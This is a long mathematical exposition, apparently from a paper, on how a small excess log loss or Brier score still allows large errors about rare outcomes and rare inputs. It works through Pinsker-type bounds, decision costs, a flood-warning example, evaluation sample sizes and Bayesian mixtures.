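The proof that strict properness is also sufficient uses the negative of the lowest achievable expected loss, which is a strictly convex function of p when the loss is strictly proper. For two distributions at least a distance r apart, the function's average over the pair exceeds its value at their midpoint. The smallest such gap over all these pairs, written ω(r), is positive for every positive r. If the forecast is a distance r from the truth, the excess loss is at least 2ω(r), so when the excess loss is small, the forecast must be close to the truth.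 For log loss on yes-or-no questions, this argument gives an error of at most √ε, which is the same rate as Pinsker's inequality with a constant 1.41 times larger.

Only a strictly proper loss can give a guarantee about the probabilities themselves. Bao and Takatsu point out that a loss that isn't strictly proper can still give a useful guarantee for one particular decision, such as choosing the likelier answer.

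Their other theorem is the square-root limit mentioned earlier. It applies to strictly proper losses whose lowest expected loss is continuous in p and which meet at least one of two conditions: the loss is strongly proper, or the ratio ω(r)/r² is continuous for small r and approaches a limit as r goes to zero. For such a loss, no guarantee of the form

distance ≤ C × (excess loss)^a

with a greater than ½ can hold for every truth and every forecast, whatever the constant C. When the lowest expected loss is smooth, the reason is simple. The excess loss and its slope are both zero at the truth, so the excess starts out growing no faster than the square of the error. The theorem doesn't require smoothness. It also covers an artificial loss that Bao and Takatsu build with a sharp corner at even odds. A designer might hope that the corner would penalise small errors more heavily, but on either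 side of it the excess is still (q − p)², so forecasting 0.3 when the truth is 0.2 adds only 0.01.

The linear rate when the true probability p is 0 or 1 doesn't contradict this theorem. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every p, and a slow rate at a single value of p, such as p = 0.5 under log loss, rules out a faster guarantee. A guarantee that covers only p = 0 and p = 1 can be linear.

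Under log loss, if the true probability p is strictly between 0 and 1, the largest error eventually shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε. It is about √(2p(1−p)ε) once ε is much smaller than both p and 1 − p. At p = 0.001, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces the largest error from 0.00214 to 0.000148, a factor of about 14. Another hundredfold reduction in ε reduces it by a factor of only about 10. For a nearly certain answer, the largest error is therefore roughly proportional to ε, as it is for a certain answer, only while ε is large compared with p's distance from 0 or 1.

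### What acting on the forecast can cost

Suppose someone chooses among several actions, and the cost of each depends on the outcome but always lies between 0 and B. Let a be the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast q, and b the action that is really cheapest under p. Writing C with a subscript for the expected cost under each distribution, the extra cost of choosing a is

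C_p(a) − C_p(b) = [C_p(a) − C_q(a)] + [C_q(a) − C_q(b)] + [C_q(b) − C_p(b)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because a is the cheapest action under q. Each of the others compares the cost of one action under two distributions, so it is at most B × TV. The extra cost is therefore at most 2B × TV, and Pinsker's inequality gives

extra expected cost ≤ B√(2ε)

Bao and Takatsu use the same reasoning for the task of choosing the most probable label.

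The extra cost can come close to this limit. Suppose a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question costs £100 and the true chance of "yes" is 0.6. A forecast just below 0.5 leads to the answer "no", which has an expected cost of £60, compared with £40 for "yes". The extra expected cost is therefore £20, and the formula's limit for the forecast's excess loss of 0.0201 nats is £20.07.

Choosing among many candidates also weakens the guarantee, because more candidates mean more chances that one of them has a badly inflated score. Li and colleagues consider a predictor that scores N candidate responses, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and selects the one with the highest score. The expected shortfall from the best candidate is at most N times the predictor's mean absolute error. If that error is 0.01, the limit for 100 candidates is 1, the entire range of rewards.

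For a fixed ε, the limit on extra cost is proportional to B. With ε = 0.0002, the limit is £2 when B is £100 and £20,000 when B is £1 million. To guarantee an extra cost of at most £1, ε must be no more than 1/(2B²), which is 0.00005 when B is £100 and 5 × 10⁻¹³ when B is £1 million.

The limit B√(2ε) can be higher than the most an owner could waste by ignoring the forecast. Suppose flood protection costs £1,000 and a flood without it costs £1 million, so protection is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 0.001. An owner who always buys protection wastes at most £1,000. The limit is lower than that only if ε is below 0.0000005. If the flood would cost £1 billion, ε has to be a million times smaller.

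Limits that account for small probabilities are more useful here. If the forecast is 0.0005 and its excess loss is known to be at most 0.0001, Pinsker's inequality only shows that the true chance is at most 0.0076, which isn't enough to decide whether to buy protection. Solving KL(p||q) = ε for p lowers that limit to 0.00085, so the owner can safely go without protection.

This guarantee also fails once the stakes are high enough. For the £1 billion flood, protection is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above one in a million. If the forecast is half that threshold and ε is still 0.0001, the true chance could be about 0.00003. Going unprotected would then have an expected cost of about £32,000, while protection costs £1,000. A forecast of half the threshold justifies going unprotected only if ε is below about a fifth of the threshold. The required ε therefore shrinks in proportion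 to 1/B, compared with 1/B² under the general limit.

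## How badly a near-optimal forecast can misjudge a rare outcome

If an event's true probability is 0.001, forecasts with an excess log loss of at most 0.001 are all close to the truth in total variation, but they can be up to 6.3 times too low or 3.1 times too high. If the true probability is 0.0001, the same limit on excess loss allows a forecast 60,000 times too low.

To see why, let the rare outcome have true probability p and let the forecast be q = p/r, which is too low by a factor of r. The excess loss is

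KL(p||q) = p ln r + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q))

The first term comes from the occasions when the rare outcome occurs. They have probability p, and the forecast loses an extra ln r nats on each. The second term is a small saving on all other occasions, when the forecast gave slightly too much probability to what happened. Since ln(1−x) is close to −x for small x, the saving is about p − q, or p(1 − 1/r). The total is

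excess loss ≈ p(ln r − 1 + 1/r)

The extra loss is proportional to p and grows roughly with the logarithm of r. Once r is large, lowering the forecast by another factor of ten adds only about 2.3p nats, which is 0.00023 nats when p is 0.0001.

The table gives the largest errors in each direction for ε = 0.001. For rare outcomes, an error in log-odds nearly equals the logarithm of the ratio.

| True probability p | Too low by a factor of | Too high by a factor of | Error in log-odds |
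|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.14 | −0.15 to +0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.49 to +0.42 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 3.1 | −1.8 to +1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 60,000 | 14 | −11 to +2.6 |
| 0.00001 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 106 | −101 to +4.7 |

When the outcome's true probability p is much larger than the forecast's excess log loss ε, the largest error in log-odds is about √(2ε/p) in either direction, so the forecast is roughly right even as a ratio. When p is much smaller than ε, the forecast can be too low by a factor of about e^(1+ε/p), which grows exponentially in 1/p. The forecast is guaranteed to be at least half of p only if ε is at most about 0.19p, or roughly 0.0000002 nats for a one-in-a-million outcome.

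In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues define a similar failure of "epistemic caution". For a small number ρ, a predictor fails on a query if it gives an answer a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior probability is below 1 − ρ, or a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ. Such a predictor gives the less likely answer at most half its posterior probability. By the formula above, its excess loss on that query is at least about 0.19ρ nats. With ρ = 0.01, an excess below 0.0019 nats on the query rules out the failure.

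### Overestimates and zeros

If a forecast for a rare outcome is m times the true probability p, its excess loss is about p(m − 1 − ln m). For large m this is close to mp, the forecast itself, because the probability added to the rare outcome is taken from the common one. A forecast with excess loss of at most ε therefore can't give a very rare outcome a probability much higher than ε. With p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, the highest forecast is 0.00136, about 14 times the true probability.

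A near-optimal forecast can give an impossible outcome a probability of about ε, here one in a thousand. Forecasting zero for a possible outcome has infinite expected loss, but a near-optimal forecast can still be low enough to be useless. When the true probability is p = 0.00001, the lowest near-optimal forecast is about 10⁻⁴⁹.

The permitted interval extends further above p than below it when measured by difference, but further below when measured by ratio. A forecast ten times too low adds 1.4p nats of expected log loss, while one ten times too high adds 6.7p, so log loss protects less against underestimating a danger than its infinite penalty at zero suggests.

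Other proper losses penalize ratio errors differently. The integral for KL used earlier to refine Pinsker's inequality weights the distance |t − p| by 1/(t(1−t)), which is close to 1/t near zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies weights of the form t^(−α) and shows that the excess loss from a fixed ratio error is proportional to p^(2−α). Log loss behaves like α = 1 near zero, so its excess loss is proportional to p. The Brier score has α = 0, so its excess loss is proportional to p² and it constrains ratios even less.

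At α = 2 the loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q. This is the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses it to score estimates of how often small language models produce particular tokens. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206, while the excess log loss is about 10⁻¹⁰ nats. The Itakura–Saito loss also reverses the asymmetry of log loss by penalizing underestimates more than overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu show that the two errors give the same loss at α = 1.5.

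### Many outcomes at once

Many questions have a long list of possible answers, each rare. For example, any particular paragraph that a language model might write in response to a prompt has a tiny probability. A predictor can badly underestimate some of these outcomes without much excess loss. The question is how much true probability the underestimated outcomes can have in total.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, bound this total. Draw an outcome from the true distribution. For any N greater than e, the chance that its true probability is at least N times its forecast probability satisfies

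P(p/q ≥ N) ≤ KL(p||q) / ln(N/e)

They derive it from a general lemma about φ-divergences, but the underestimation formula gives a shorter proof. Both distributions sum to 1, so adding Σq − Σp to the KL divergence changes nothing. As Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, writes it,

KL(p||q) = Σ (pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − pᵢ + qᵢ)

Every term of this sum is at least zero. If the forecast for outcome i is too low by a factor of r, its term is exactly pᵢ(ln r − 1 + 1/r), which increases with r. Each outcome with a ratio of at least N therefore contributes at least pᵢ(ln N − 1 + 1/N). Adding up those outcomes and dropping the rest gives

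P(p/q ≥ N) ≤ KL(p||q) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

Dropping the 1/N gives the simpler version, since ln N − 1 is ln(N/e).

If a forecast's excess loss is 0.001 nats, the outcomes it underrates by a factor of at least 10 have a combined true probability of at most 0.00071. For a factor of 1,000 the limit is 0.00017, and for a factor of a million it is 0.00008. The limit falls slowly because the loss grows only with the logarithm of the factor.

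The bound is nearly tight when a single rare outcome accounts for the whole excess. Chen and colleagues use a yes-or-no question with a true probability of p and a forecast of p/N, for which the KL divergence is at most p(ln N − ½ + 1/(2N)). As p shrinks, the divergence approaches p(ln N − 1 + 1/N) and the sharper bound becomes exact. The pair 0.0001 and 0.0001/60,000 is an example. The bound is loose when the excess comes from milder errors. A forecast of 0.4777 for a true probability of 0.5 also has an excess of 0.001 nats, but it doesn't understate the probability of either answer by more than 5 per cent.

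The same sum also limits overestimates. The outcomes that the forecast overrates at least tenfold have a combined forecast probability of at most KL/0.67, which is 0.0015 for an excess loss of 0.001 nats. A sample from the predictor will therefore rarely be one of these outcomes.

Chen and colleagues studied the common practice of drawing N responses from a language model and keeping the best one. If the model gives the good responses a total probability far below 1/N, N draws will probably miss them. The bound implies that N should be about e^(1+KL/δ) to bring the combined true probability of the underrated responses below a target δ. With a divergence of 1 nat and a target of 0.1, that is again about 60,000 draws. A divergence of 1 nat is not unusual for a long response, because excess loss adds up across tokens, and 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The bound describes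 the worst case, and it was sometimes far too pessimistic in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Outcomes that never appear in the data

We have so far taken the excess loss as given, but a learner has to achieve it from a finite number of observations. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.001, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 independent observations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Maximum likelihood, which picks the forecast with the lowest average log loss on the data, sets the forecast to the observed frequency, which in that case is zero.

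This makes the expected KL divergence of maximum likelihood infinite for any finite number of observations, n, because there is always some chance that the outcome never appears. With fewer than about 1/p observations, it is often missing. With 10,000 observations, the chance that it is missing falls to about 0.00005, but the expectation is still infinite.

More data eventually makes the problem negligible in practice. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) proves that maximum likelihood with n observations does well with probability at least 1 − δ if each of the K outcomes has a true probability of at least 32 ln(K/δ)/n. For a yes-or-no question whose rarer outcome has probability p = 0.001, this condition requires about 118,000 observations at 95 per cent confidence. The learner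 can't check the condition, because it depends on the unknown p.

An infinite divergence can make a forecast look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues point out that in the yes-or-no case, maximum likelihood either has enough data to get within a factor of 2 or misses an outcome that is rare anyway. An outcome with a probability above 0.003 has less than a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 observations. The KL bound gives no limit when the divergence is infinite, so they also prove one based on the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² and never exceeds 1:

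P(p/q ≥ N) ≤ 2N/(√N − 1)² × (squared Hellinger distance)

If the forecast assigns zero probability to an outcome whose true probability is 0.001, the squared distance is about 0.0005. For very large N, the limit is then about 0.001, which is correct.

The classical way to avoid forecasting zero probability for unseen outcomes is the Laplace estimator, which adds 1 to the count of every outcome. Mourtada cites a bound of ln(1 + (d−1)/(n+1)) on its expected divergence from the true distribution, whatever that distribution is, for d outcomes and n observations. With two outcomes and 1,000 observations, the bound is about 0.001 nats. But an excess loss of about 1/n does not guarantee that the ratio of forecast to true probability is close to 1 for outcomes with probabilities of about 1/n, and outcomes that rare are also the ones likely to be missing from the data.

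No estimator can avoid this problem entirely. In one of Mourtada's proofs, one outcome is either certain or shares a little probability with one of several rare outcomes. Suppose that 1,000 observations all show the common outcome. This always happens if the common outcome is certain, but it also happens about 5 per cent of the time if a rare outcome has probability 0.003. A forecaster who reserves 0.003 for a single rare outcome loses 0.003 nats if the common one is certain. One who reserves 0.0001 loses only 0.0001 nats if the common one is certain, but 0.007 nats if the rare one has probability 0.003. If there are 1,000 candidates for the rare outcome, the forecaster has to divide the reserve among them. Even a total reserve of 0.003 then gives each candidate only 0.000003, which leads to an excess loss of 0.021 nats if one of them has probability 0.003.

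### Probability floors

A designer can rule out extreme underestimates by mixing the forecast with a uniform one. With K possible outcomes and a mixing fraction γ, the new forecast is

q′ = (1−γ)q + γ/K

A forecast over K outcomes can be mixed with the uniform distribution, with weight γ on the uniform. Each outcome keeps at least (1−γ) times its old probability, so its loss rises by at most −ln(1−γ) nats, which is about 0.0010005 nats when γ = 0.001. Each outcome also gets a probability of at least γ/K, so its loss is at most ln(K/γ) nats, and the forecast can understate an outcome with true probability p by a factor of at most pK/γ.

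On a yes-or-no question with γ = 0.001, the floor is 0.0005 and the highest possible loss is 7.6 nats. With this floor, the forecast can underrate an outcome with a true probability of 0.001 by a factor of at most 2. But its probability for a one-in-a-million outcome is at least 500 times too high, and the floor makes that outcome hard to distinguish from one a thousand times rarer. The floor also gets lower as the number of outcomes grows. The models that Wu and Hilton studied choose among 48,262 tokens, so the same γ would give each token a floor of only about 0.00000002.

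Adding a constant c to every count is the same as mixing the observed frequencies with a uniform forecast that has weight γ = Kc/(n + Kc). The Laplace estimator therefore keeps every probability above a floor, which falls as data accumulate. Mourtada shows that the best constant depends on how much confidence the learner wants. For a guarantee that fails with probability of order δ, the best constant is the larger of 1 and ln(1/δ)/K. With two outcomes and δ = 0.001, this is about 3.5.

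Limited precision also sets a minimum probability. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the released probabilities are multiples of 2^(−B) strictly between 0 and 1, where B is the number of binary digits. If B were 16, the lowest would be about 0.000015. The loss on any answer would then be at most 11.1 nats, but the probability released for a one-in-a-billion event would be at least 15,000 times too high.

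Floors also matter when the model class doesn't contain the truth. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error of log-loss training when all forecasts stay between γ and 1−γ. The limit grows only with the square root of ln(1/γ), so lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by at most about 41 per cent.

Mixing a small amount of any distribution, not only a uniform one, into a forecast adds little to its expected log loss, so a near-optimal forecast can badly misjudge rare outcomes. Suppose the damage from a storm, in millions of pounds, has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Take this distribution as the forecast, but mix in 0.1 per cent of a distribution whose chance of exceeding x is 1/(1+x). The excess loss (now computed with probability densities) is at most 0.0010005 nats, but the forecast chance of damage above £30 million is about 340 million times too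 high, and the forecast's expected damage is infinite.

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) uses the same kind of mixture to prove a general result. For any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, and any truth for which a heavier-tailed alternative exists, forecasts with a different tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best. Changing the scoring rule therefore doesn't solve the problem. Log loss does penalize the opposite mistake in this example, since the excess loss is infinite if the truth is the heavy-tailed mixture and the forecast is purely exponential.

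### When the rare outcome is a costly harm

The expected cost of a harm is its probability times its size, so if the probability is wrong by some factor, the expected cost is wrong by the same factor. A harm of £10 billion with a probability of 0.0001 has an expected cost of £1 million. If a forecast makes the probability 60,000 times too low, the expected cost comes out at about £17.

A harm with a probability of 0.0001 per exposure has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in 10,000 independent exposures. Under the low forecast, that chance would be one in 60,000. Parulekar and Liu give the scale of deployment as one reason to estimate rare failures of language models accurately, since with enough use an improbable failure is almost certain to happen.

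Near-optimal forecasts can rank two dangers in the wrong order. Suppose one action causes a disaster with probability 0.0001 and another with probability 0.000001. Forecasts of 0.00000001 for the first and 0.001 for the second each have an excess loss below 0.001 nats. These forecasts make the first action look 100,000 times safer than the second, although it is 100 times more dangerous. This matters for any rule that compares ratios of risk, including guardrails that compare the log-odds of harm.

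Whether underestimating or overestimating is worse depends on how the estimate is used. Parulekar and Liu note that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditing effort. They compared ways of estimating how often transformers with one to four layers output particular tokens on random inputs. Their own method was less biased and generally did better when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

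Measuring such ratios directly takes a lot of data. Wu and Hilton observe that when a probability is far below one over the number of samples, the sample frequency is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference values for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Parulekar and Liu calculate that even with that many inputs, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, giving a relative standard error of about 48 per cent.

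## How averaging over inputs leaves rare inputs loosely constrained

A near-optimal predictor can also be badly wrong about an outcome that is certain, if the input is rare. Excess loss is an average over D, so a rare input adds little to it unless the predictor gives the true outcome an extremely small probability.

Suppose a flood-warning service receives a daily report of rainfall, river levels and dam sensor readings from each of 1,000 valleys, and forecasts the chance of a flood there within 24 hours. For ordinary reports, the true chance is 0.01. One report in a million shows that an upstream dam has failed, which makes a flood certain. The service receives 365,000 reports a year, so it gets a dam-failure report about once every three years.

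Two predictors correctly forecast 0.01 on every ordinary report. After a dam failure, the dam-aware predictor forecasts 1, while the dam-blind predictor ignores the dam sensors and still forecasts 0.01. The dam-blind predictor's excess loss on that report is ln(100), or 4.6 nats. Because only one report in a million follows a dam failure, its average excess loss over all reports is 0.0000046 nats.

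A third predictor that handled dam failures perfectly but forecast 0.011 on ordinary reports would have an excess loss of 0.000047 nats, ten times that of the dam-blind predictor. Anyone choosing between the two by average loss would choose the dam-blind one.

### The limit for a group of inputs

Take any group of inputs with total frequency m. The average excess loss is made up of two parts:

m × (average excess within the group) + (1−m) × (average excess outside it) ≤ ε

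The excess is never negative on any input, so the second part is at least zero. Therefore

average excess within the group ≤ ε/m

A predictor reaches this limit if its overall excess is ε and it is exactly right on every input outside the group. The table shows the limit for ε = 0.001. The last column assumes that each input in the group has only one possible answer, and gives the lowest probability the predictor could assign to that answer throughout the group.

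| Frequency of the group | Largest average excess (nats) | Lowest probability for a certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.905 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.000045 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

For dam failures, the limit rules out only forecasts that are practically zero. To guarantee a forecast of at least 0.5 after a dam failure, ε would have to be at most 0.0000007.

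Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, uses the same bound for losses between 0 and 1. The goal of multi-group learning is a single predictor that does nearly as well on every group in a large collection as the best available model for that group. Okoroafor gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will have an adverse outcome. We can learn little from its average error about how well it predicts for older patients or the patients of one clinic.

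Multi-group learning has to impose its requirement on each group separately, because a predictor can beat the available models on some patients and so have a low average loss despite failing on others. Excess log loss doesn't have this problem, because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities on any input. But the guarantee for small groups is still weak, and strengthening it takes a lot of data. To achieve a fixed excess within every group of frequency m or more, Okoroafor's general algorithm uses a number of samples that grows roughly like 1/m². The number grows like 1/m if each input belongs to only a few groups and the learner can list them.

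### How many inputs can have a large error

The ε/m bound applies to a group specified in advance. We can also limit the number of inputs with large errors, wherever they are. Let T be the total variation between forecast and truth on an input. By Pinsker's inequality, T² is at most half the excess loss on that input, so the average of T² over D is at most ε/2. If T is above τ on a fraction f of inputs, those inputs alone contribute at least fτ² to the average. Therefore

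f ≤ ε/(2τ²)

The last step uses Markov's inequality, which Seldin describes as relatively weak in general but exact for some distributions. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) combines it with Pinsker's inequality in the same way to bound how often a model's predictions are far from the truth. The proof then replaces the excess loss with the full log loss, which makes the bound looser but doesn't require knowing the entropy.

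With ε = 0.001, at most 5 per cent of inputs can have a total variation above 0.1. This bound is nearly tight, since a predictor could forecast 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5 on 4.9 per cent of inputs and be exactly right on the rest.

The bound is looser for large errors. It allows a total variation above 0.99 on up to 0.051 per cent of inputs, and using the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in the same argument lowers this to 0.026 per cent.

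### The cost of reversing an answer

If the true answer is certain and the predictor gives it probability η, the excess loss on that input is ln(1/η), which is 4.6 nats at η = 1 per cent and 13.8 nats at one in a million. The excess loss is similar when the answer is nearly certain. For example, forecasting 0.01 when the true chance is 0.99 gives an excess loss of 4.5 nats.

A predictor with an excess loss of 0.001 nats can therefore make confident errors on 0.001/4.6, or about 0.02 per cent, of inputs if it gives the true answer a probability of η = 1 per cent on them. If η is one in a million, it can make them on 0.007 per cent. Reducing η by a factor of 10,000 reduces the share of inputs only by a factor of three, because the loss on each error grows with the logarithm of 1/η.

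In the flood example, 0.001 nats is enough for the predictor to reverse its answer in 217 situations that each occur once in a million reports.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose the service tests the two predictors on separate random samples of reports and compares their average losses. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula which here becomes

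n = 7.85 × variance / (difference in average loss)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and detection rate. When the predictors are tested on separate samples, the variances of their losses add. On an ordinary report, each predictor loses 4.605 nats if there is a flood and 0.010 nats if there isn't, so the variance of each one's loss is about 0.209. Their average losses differ by 0.0000046 nats. To detect that difference, each predictor needs about 155 billion reports, or more than 400,000 years of operation.

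Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin uses to choose a sample size without knowing the variance, requires even more reports. Measuring one predictor's average loss to within 0.0000046 nats with 95 per cent confidence would take 1.8 trillion.

Testing both predictors on the same reports requires far fewer reports. The predictors' losses then differ only after a dam failure, so the noise from ordinary floods cancels. The variance of the difference in loss is 0.000021, so the formula gives 7.8 million reports.

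Even that is more than necessary. The formula treats the average difference as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when the sample contains about eight dam failures. A single dam report is enough to show that the forecasts disagree. The chance that n reports include no dam failure is (1−m)ⁿ, or about e^(−mn), so 3 million reports, which the service would collect in about eight years, give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. As m shrinks, the number of reports needed grows like 1/m if the forecasts are tested on the same reports and like 1/m² if they are tested on separate samples.

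Using the same questions for both models helps much less with real pairs because they differ a little on most questions. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference between their scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) looked at HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and found that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models falls from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 if testers use the same problems for both and average over repeated answers.

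The comparison also needs a second predictor that doesn't share the fault. If both predictors ignored the dam, they would agree on every report, and the service wouldn't discover the error until the flood happened.

Checking calibration wouldn't help much either. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time, and likewise for other forecasts. The dam-blind predictor always forecasts 1 per cent, and floods follow 1.0001 per cent of its reports.

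These sample sizes assume that the tester draws reports at random. Someone who thought of dam failures could write a few such reports and find the error in minutes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) automated this kind of search by training a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail, using failures of earlier and weaker versions of the same agent. For a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to find a fall, and the guided search took 33. The method depends on the final agent failing in situations similar to those where the earlier versions failed.

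### Harm grows with the damage but the loss does not

Suppose that the service issues a warning whenever the forecast is above 0.1, and that a dam failure without a warning causes £1 billion of avoidable damage. If the service uses the dam-blind predictor, it never issues one. The expected harm is one millionth of £1 billion, or £1,000, per report, which comes to £365 million a year. If new building in the valleys raises the damage to £10 billion, the expected harm rises to £10,000 per report, but the excess loss is still 0.0000046 nats.

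With B for the damage, the two quantities are

expected harm = m × B

excess loss = m × ln(1/η)

The second formula doesn't include B, so a limit on excess loss doesn't by itself limit the harm. At ε = 0.001, a predictor could make this kind of error on 0.02 per cent of reports. If each error cost £1 billion, the expected harm would be about £217,000 per report. Keeping it below £1 would require an ε of at most 0.0000000046, or a tenth of that if each error cost ten times as much.

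*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) notes that decisions that are best on average may not withstand rare catastrophes. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, adds that even a correct probability for a yes-or-no event can be a poor guide to harm, because the size of the damage also varies. For example, if large losses follow a power law with exponent 1.15, losses above a high threshold average 7.7 times the threshold. Someone who knew the exact chance of passing the threshold, but assumed the damage would equal the threshold, would underestimate the expected harm by that factor.

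An input that is rare in testing may occur many times in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still give dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, and found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

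The frequency of an input can also change. Parulekar and Liu note that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, can make rare failures much more common in use than in training.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors on a few inputs

Predictors with the same excess loss can distribute their errors very differently. At one extreme, a predictor is slightly wrong on every input. The average of T can't exceed √(ε/2), because it is at most the square root of the average of T². Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for small errors at even odds, so if every question has even odds, a predictor's average error can be of order √ε.

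At the other extreme, a predictor can be exactly right on almost every input and reverse its answer on the rest. With η = 1 per cent, its average error is 0.99 × ε/4.6, which is of order ε.

| Excess loss ε | Predictor | Inputs affected | Error on each | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Slightly wrong everywhere | All | 0.0223 | 0.0223 |
| 0.001 | Reverses a few answers | 0.022% | 0.99 | 0.000215 |
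| 0.00001 | Slightly wrong everywhere | All | 0.00224 | 0.00224 |
| 0.00001 | Reverses a few answers | 0.00022% | 0.99 | 0.00000215 |

At ε = 0.001, the predictor that reverses a few answers is about 100 times closer to the truth on average. Reducing ε makes spread-out errors smaller, but it only makes concentrated errors less frequent. On an input that is still affected, the error is as large after a hundredfold reduction in ε as it was before.

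(The order √ε depends on the questions being uncertain. If every answer is certain, the average error is at most about ε however the predictor spreads its errors.)

These bounds allow errors to concentrate on rare inputs but don't imply that they will. The predictor that forecasts 0.011 on ordinary reports and makes no error on dam failures satisfies the same bounds as the dam-blind one. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, construct sequence predictors with similarly concentrated errors by altering the forecasts that follow an improbable opening. This proves that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

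A training set of 100,000 reports has a 90 per cent chance of containing no dam failure, in which case the training loss gives no direct information about forecasts after one. A network might still get those forecasts right, because it has learned from other reports that a sudden release of water causes floods, or it might treat the dam sensors as noise. Which of these happens depends on which members of the near-optimal set are typical and on how training chooses among them.

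### The Brier score has the same weakness

The ε/m bound holds for every proper loss because its derivation requires only that the excess be an average of nonnegative terms. On a yes-or-no question, the excess Brier score is the squared error, so the fraction of inputs with an error above τ is at most ε/τ², and Pinsker's inequality isn't needed. Errors spread over every input can again average √ε. With an excess Brier score of 0.001, predictions can also be completely reversed on 0.1 per cent of inputs.

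The dam-blind predictor's excess Brier score is 0.99² on one report in a million, or 0.00000098 on average. This is smaller than its excess log loss, but the score's ordinary variation is smaller in the same proportion, so telling the predictors apart by their average Brier scores on separate samples would again take about 155 billion reports per predictor.

The Brier score penalises forecasts of zero less severely than log loss does. Forecasting exactly zero after a dam failure would have an infinite log loss, but would raise the average Brier score by only 0.000001. *The problem with the Brier score* criticises the score for penalising zero forecasts of rare outcomes so lightly. When the true chance is 0.1, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above a forecast of 0.25, while log loss ranks 0.25 higher.

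Squared error has the same problem when models predict quantities instead of probabilities. *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors* (2021) finds that large errors on rare events barely affect the mean squared error. Dividing each squared error by the frequency of the true value gives rare events more weight, but models trained this way often predict too many of them.

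## Approximate Bayesian predictors in environments with low prior weight

A dam failure spoils one forecast, but a rare event can spoil thousands when the predictor's input is a growing sequence, such as a document processed by a language model. An improbable opening then becomes part of the input to every later forecast.

In sequence prediction, the predictor gives probabilities for the next symbol, sees that symbol, and moves on to the one after. The probability that a predictor ρ gives to a whole sequence is the product of its forecasts along the way, so the log loss on the sequence is the sum of the losses on its symbols. KL divergence adds up in the same way. If a process μ generates the sequence, the chain rule gives

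KL(μ||ρ) = Σ E KL(μ(·|past) || ρ(·|past))

The sum runs over the symbols, and E averages over the pasts that μ produces.

### The Bayesian mixture

Call each process that might be generating the data an environment. The posterior predictive forecasts described earlier come from a mixture of environments ν, with prior weights w(ν) that sum to 1:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

After an opening x, the weight of ν becomes w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x), so environments that predicted the opening well gain weight. Suppose the daily chance of rain is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior weights. After three wet days, the environment with the 0.8 chance has weight 64/65, and the mixture gives rain a probability of 0.79. The Laplace estimator is also a mixture, with equal weight on every constant chance between 0 and 1. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, recalls that Laplace used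 it to forecast whether the sun would rise, although sunrises on different days are clearly not independent.

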